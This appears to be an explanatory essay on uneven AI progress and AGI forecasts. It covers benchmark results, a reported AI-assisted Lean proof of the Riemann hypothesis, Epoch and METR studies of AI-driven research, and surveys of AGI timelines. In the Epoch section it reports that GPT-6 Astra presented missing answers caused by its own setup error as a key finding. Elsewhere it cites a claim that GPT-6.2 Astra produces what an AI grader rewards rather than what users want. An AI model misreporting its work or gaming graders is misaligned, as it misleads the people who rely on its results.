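Scores on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, have risen quickly. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% in Journal du Net's comparison. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 51.4% this autumn, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

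### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The argument from fragmented data predicts that mathematics will be one of AI's best subjects, because mathematicians publish their work and software can check every step of a proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is the sum

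ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the function to other values of *s*, including complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from a well-understood set, every *s* at which the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2. If true, the hypothesis limits how irregularly the primes can be spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

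The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose which approaches to explore, while Claude proposed and developed arguments and contributed more towards the end. Alpöge admits he doesn't yet understand all of the proof. Instead of an ordinary paper, he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from basic logical axioms, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

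A proof can pass this check without establishing the intended result. The code might prove a different statement, assume something unproven or exploit a bug in the checker. The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, looked for these faults and found none. On 21 November they declared "full confidence" in the proof, in a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent checkers had accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect one.

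unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that the statement Alpöge proved is identical to the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, separately confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not every broader version.

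It would therefore be very surprising if the proof were wrong. Formal recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which would still fill 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page.

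Claude's success fits the prediction that AI will excel in mathematics. Claude had no existing proof to copy, so the result also shows that a system can go beyond the human record where it has good material to start from and a reliable way to catch mistakes. But Alpöge chose the problem and the early directions, so the proof isn't evidence that Claude could run a research programme alone.

### Long and open-ended projects

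In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, and held them to the standard expected of staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

The models were better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a simple one.

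AI has improved here too. In a February trial, it failed every task that one Epoch researcher gave it from his own job. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. But newer models have not closed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees.

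Models can manage much longer projects when the goal is clearly defined. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself or other agents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop, with windows, disk drivers and an installer. This is Anthropic's own account of one project. Anyone can check whether an operating system boots, and programmers have published the code of several existing systems.

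Success in business is harder to check. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, describes asking Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects, then read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. A developer would have to wait months for sales figures to know whether to reward the idea, and a good idea might fail for unrelated reasons.

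Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, a standard that excludes much of a doctor's work.

### Writing and robots

Developers have trillions of words of prose, so the subject isn't fragmented in that respect, but they don't agree about which prose is good. Models already do some practical writing well. In GDPval, Claude matched or beat professionals at much of an editor's work. Reports were also among the few freelance projects that early systems completed successfully.

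The evidence on longer and more literary writing is mostly opinion. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel and asked them to predict what came next. In comments that thezvi quotes, she says models write better when asked to predict the next passage than to write one, because a request to write brings out their mannerisms. If so, models learn more about good prose in pretraining than they normally use, and collecting more novels may not help much. Piper's test was informal and covered one genre, but other researchers could repeat it with human judges.

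Later training may be part of the problem. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra writes more directly and with less filler than before. But in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would reward and poor at working out what a user wants. A developer might expect this after training a model on an imperfect substitute for human judgement.

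In robotics, useful recordings are scarce, but a simulator can check whether a task succeeded. On RoboDojo, a test in which models control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 also controls physical robots much better than earlier models, even in tasks it was never explicitly trained on. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes the company's examples, which include unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube.

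If Anthropic is right, this is some of the best evidence against premise 3, because the skill must have come largely from other kinds of training. The evidence is weaker the more that training resembled the task, and a model with no explicit training on a task may still have practiced closely related ones. Some systems built specifically for robots still beat Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo. Neither the simulator nor the bottle cap tests whether a robot could safely feel a patient's abdomen.

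### Where the gaps fall

The table compares these results with the two things a developer needs, according to the argument. The entries for records and scoring are rough judgements.

| Work | Public records | Reliable automatic scoring | Recent performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Plentiful | Yes | Proofs of famous open problems |
| Programming | Plentiful | Often | An operating system in eight days |
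| Literary prose | Plentiful | No | Weak, in many readers' opinion |
| Commissioned design | Many finished works, few working files | No | Most projects fail |
| Planning research | Many papers, few records of planning | No | Below the standard for staff |
| Controlling robots | Scarce | In simulation | Improving quickly |
| Transcribing music | Plentiful | Yes, in principle | Fails |

Performance matches the scoring column better than the records column. Models seem to struggle with prose, which has plentiful records but poor scoring. They are improving quickly at robot control, which has few records but good scoring in simulation. The evidence therefore supports the part of the argument about inconsistent rewards more strongly than the part about missing data.

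Fragmented records and inconsistent rewards don't explain why models fail at music transcription. A developer could have software play millions of written scores, train a model to recover the notes, and use a program to check every answer. Developers may not have tried very hard, since programming is worth far more to them. Their priorities could also explain some of the other gaps, which would then close when developers worked on them.

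Several of the measured gaps are closing. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year, and RoboDojo scores more than doubled from one version of Fable to the next. But these tests leave out much of the work for which data are most fragmented. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical labour and any project that requires direct contact with a client, and GDPval is limited to mainly digital jobs, so neither tests whether a model can, for example, calm a frightened father.

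### Whether the tests overstate ability

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that high benchmark scores rarely predict how an AI system will perform in the world. One reason is contamination, meaning that the training data included the test questions or very similar ones. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

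Models can fail when a question changes slightly. In one problem that Mitchell quotes, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190, but irrelevant details like this made several models do much worse. A system can also be right for the wrong reason. A network trained to recognise malignant skin lesions had learned partly to look for rulers, because doctors often photograph dangerous lesions next to one.

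Mitchell uses the term "jagged intelligence" for this mixture of excellent and surprisingly poor performance on similar problems. She says that in people, but not in AI, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks. Her claim is compatible with the strong general factor in model scores, because that factor describes differences between models, while she is describing which problems a single model can solve.

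Her explanation also differs from the argument about fragmented data, because she attributes jaggedness to how models learn. In her account, models mostly predict text passively, while people have bodies, curiosity and a stake in what happens. If she is right, filling the gaps in the data wouldn't be enough to even out models' abilities. But her examples of simple mistakes come from older models, and Mollick finds that the weaknesses of Fable 5.2 are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. GPT-6 Astra's failed experiment at Epoch is a better current example, because the model could run a complicated study but missed its own mistake.

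SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming, shows how unreliable a benchmark can be. It contains 500 real problems from public software projects, and a model's fix has to pass a set of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, and concluded that it was no longer a good measure of programming ability. In September, a separate review by Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

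Faulty tests understate what models can do, while leaked answers overstate it. At least 82 of the 500 problems had faulty tests, so a nearly perfect score would be suspicious. The model might have passed those problems only by remembering the particular fixes the tests accept.

Benchmarks of professional work can have the opposite bias. Language models helped make the tasks harder in APEX-Agents, which tests the work of bankers, consultants and lawyers. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* finds it unclear how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* doesn't endorse the benchmark it describes either, and labels it "Not enough info".

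Optimists can reply that contamination is a good reason to distrust a particular score but can't account for all the progress, because models are also improving on problems whose answers couldn't have leaked. Nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example. In the Remote Labor Index, 230 of the 240 projects are private and human evaluators judge the results, so neither memorised answers nor a lenient AI judge can easily explain the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%.

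Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. A user named Eli Tyre reports spending 70 hours on software that would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours to build, but the 7,000-hour estimate came from Fable. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting as more people use AI, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours of work. Clients are finding uses for AI and are still paying people to work on those projects.

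## How forecasts depend on the breadth required

Because AI progress is uneven, forecasts of AGI depend heavily on which abilities the forecaster requires. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will match people at programming in 2028, at most office jobs in 2035 and at calming frightened parents in 2060. If one requires only programming, she will predict AGI in 2028. If the other requires all three abilities, he will predict 2060, when AI matches people at the last of them. Their forecasts differ by 32 years only because they define AGI differently.

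### What the forecasters required

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrow milestone called the "automated coder". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so useful that a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

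Part of that change came from a lower requirement. Kokotajlo's estimate relies on time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. He had thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced this to one year. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he assumed, this reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that one of the method's "huge weaknesses" is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

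Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has two questions about when a single AI system will pass a set of tests. A "weakly general" AI must pass a simple Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by exchanging text. It must also score 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns, do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and explore every room in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. The "first general" AI must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, assemble a model car from instructions, average 90% on exam questions in 57 subjects with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. Assembling the model car is the only physical task on either list, which may explain part of the four-year gap between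 the two forecasts.

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. It defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% of the invited researchers responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Staff at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

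The broadest recent survey of office work is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

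| Milestone | Required breadth | Forecasters and date of forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Software engineering | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Weakly general AI | Four tests | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI | Four harder tests, one of them physical | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Published AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
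| AGI | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel, April to May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Published AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

The panel's date of 2050 assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so the panel's even-odds date is closer to 2057 than to 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave a conditional median of 2047.

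Breadth doesn't explain the 56 years between AI Impacts' two dates. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the gap to the time needed for economic deployment, but AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. More likely, the occupation questions made people think of hard cases. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named one that they expected to be among the last, which may have made them think harder about what automating every occupation would require.

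Earlier rounds had the same gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023, gave 2047 as the date for every task and 2116 for every occupation. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people report the task date far more often than the occupation date, and recommends combining the two. Quoting only 2042 therefore makes researchers sound more confident than they are.

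Forecast dates also depend on the quality of work required. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) had experienced workers judge AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from O\*NET and suitable for a language model. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Progress was broad, with few sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks, which counts against the expectation that poorly documented work will be left far behind. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. But the paper counts work of minimally sufficient quality as a success, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to imagine a system that beats nine in ten professionals in every occupation. The two forecasts may therefore both be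 right.

### The survey behind the 76% figure

Sceptics often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey received 475 responses, mostly from academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of those who answered said unlikely or very unlikely.

The question was about methods rather than dates, so a researcher could give that answer and still expect AGI by 2030 if she thought someone would soon invent a better approach. It was also unclear what "scaling up" included. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length were only a few months old, and respondents may not have been thinking of developers buying thousands of practice environments.

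The mix of respondents probably affected the result too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical than company staff about explosive progress. Company staff see unpublished results, but they also have a financial reason to be optimistic.

Some of the reasons for doubt have since weakened. In 2025, Francesca Rossi, a past president of AAAI, told Brodsky in *Beyond big models* that models could solve olympiad problems yet failed at arithmetic a schoolchild could do. Mathematics is now one of their strongest subjects. Rossi's suggested remedy, pairing a neural network with a component that checks its answers by explicit logic, has held up better. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on such a checker, Lean. Developers have changed their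 methods as well as scaling them, so the progress since 2025 doesn't show that the 76% were wrong.

Cybernews, a technology publication, surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. Of these, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough and 26.2% said they might be. Yet 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 19 respondents must have held both majority views, so they expect the breakthrough soon. Only 3.9% thought AGI could never be built. The fall from 76% to 52.4% may not reflect a change of opinion, because Cybernews worded its question differently and surveyed a different, much smaller sample.

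### Getting breadth from automated AI research

The AI Futures Project also forecasts a very broad milestone, so breadth can't explain its early date. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for a less strict standard. Those experts answered six months earlier, but Kokotajlo was already far more optimistic than they were.

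Forecasters disagree mainly about whether one narrow skill can produce all the others. Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such a system could be useless in a clinic but still invent a training method that lets a model learn billing from 50 claims instead of 5,000, in which case premise 3 would no longer hold. It could also write practice environments and graders for thousands of jobs at little cost, which would weaken premise 4.

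AI research is well documented. It is also fairly easy to score, because many experiments produce a number that shows which version did better. But an automated researcher would still need a way to tell whether a new method had taught a model to calm a frightened father. It also couldn't make hospitals release their records faster, though that wouldn't matter if its methods made those records unnecessary.

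The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that scores on the company's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. They attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate, the figure Lifland and colleagues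 use.

Other company figures support the same conclusion. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude now writes more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each day of human labour. These figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than results. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's measured progress doubled. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

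METR's estimate is limited evidence about breadth because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify. A doubling there doesn't show that progress on work that is hard to score has doubled. METR warned that the index might exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question METR's independence because it relies on the company for access.

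Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers the most direct evidence against rapid automation. Using figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time only on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The OpenAI estimate is already adjusted for unclear or impossible requests. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

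Naam's short tasks and METR's doubling are compatible. An assistant that reliably does 16-minute jobs can save a researcher a lot of time if she divides up the work and checks the results, and METR found that Anthropic's staff use AI mainly this way. To replace her, AI would have to exercise good judgement for much longer. This is hard, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and because it can take a long time to learn whether a change improved a model.

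Forecasters were doubtful before the METR report. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years of progress would be compressed into two within the next few years, and superforecasters gave 8%. That would be a threefold speed-up lasting two years, well above METR's central estimate. Even after the METR report, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

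Doubling the speed of progress wouldn't fill the largest gaps quickly. The weak ability in the earlier example needed 31 more yearly generations to reach the human level, so it would still take more than 15 years. Automated AI research would lead to general intelligence early only if the acceleration keeps growing, or if an automated researcher finds a method that makes the weak abilities much easier to learn.

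### Several obstacles at once

In a 2026 preprint, Lijo argues that critics of AGI have made their case too easy to answer by relying on one obstacle at a time. He describes four, and doesn't claim that any of them is fatal alone:

- the energy and computing power required;
- the lack of anything like a child's development or a culture's accumulated learning;
- weak generalisation about causes, which he connects with having a body;
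- the absence of any general specification of what it would mean to exceed human intelligence.

He argues that together they rule out any plausible path from current methods to a system that matches and exceeds human intelligence in less than ten years. He says he is not claiming that AGI is impossible in principle.

How much the combination adds depends on how the obstacles are related. The chance of overcoming all four is

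P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*) × P(*D* given *A*, *B* and *C*),

where each letter stands for overcoming one obstacle. Suppose each has an even chance. If they are independent, the result is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If they stand or fall together, because one discovery would remove them all, it is 50%. The same four obstacles can thus leave AGI very unlikely or as likely as not.

Lijo's main claim is that the obstacles are related in a third way, in which fixing any one makes at least one other harder to solve. For example, giving a model a simulated childhood in a simulated body would require far more computing power. If solving each obstacle reduced the chance of solving the next, so that the chances were 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the chance of solving all four would be 1.2%.

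But some fixes would help with several obstacles. A method that learned as efficiently as a child would need less data and so less computing power, and it would probably also generalise better. If solving one obstacle raised the chance of solving each of the others to 80%, the chance of solving all four would be 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 26%. An automated AI researcher might link the obstacles even more closely, since it could work on all of them. Lijo gives a reason to consider the obstacles together, but efficient learning shows that solving one needn't make another harder.

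The number of obstacles also depends on how someone divides them. Splitting each of the four into two independent even chances would reduce the estimate from 6% to 0.4% without any new evidence. A system could also match people without anyone specifying what would exceed them. Removing that obstacle raises the estimate to 12.5%, if the remaining three are independent. Developers have also built programs that exceed people at chess and Go without a general account of superior intelligence, although those games define winning.

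Lijo lists what would refute him: sufficient sample efficiency, sufficient transfer without retraining, or a documented breakthrough in specifying and building intelligence beyond the human level. Part of his evidence was that the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. GPT-6 Astra has since learned most of the benchmark's games without retraining. This is progress towards meeting his transfer condition, though short games with definite goals are a small sample of human work. Lijo rightly places the burden of proof on those who call AGI inevitable, since even a 50% chance is far from inevitable.

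### How past predictions turned out

Sceptics have made some of their worst forecasts about mathematics. Williams recounts that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. Williams contrasts this forecast with Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well.

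Forecasters have also underestimated progress in programming. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Claude Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

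Even people known for short timelines underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If METR's estimate is too high, these forecasts were more accurate than they now look.

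Optimistic forecasts of when AI would take over whole kinds of work have been too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That didn't happen in time, although AI's share of Anthropic's own merged code has since passed 90%. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three predictions as missed, though its verdict on Altman is debatable because programmers were already using AI agents in 2025. In September 2026 it counted one success among five settled forecasts. That isn't a fair measure of forecasters in general, because the site selects the most publicized predictions.

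*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress in its first year than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 75%, a year of the scenario takes about 16 months. They were grading their own work, but they published a result that counted against them.

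The oldest failed prediction in the Ledger was partly right but too broad. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software has since become good at finding many abnormalities in scans, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who also perform procedures, advise other doctors and decide what an ambiguous image means for a particular patient. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.
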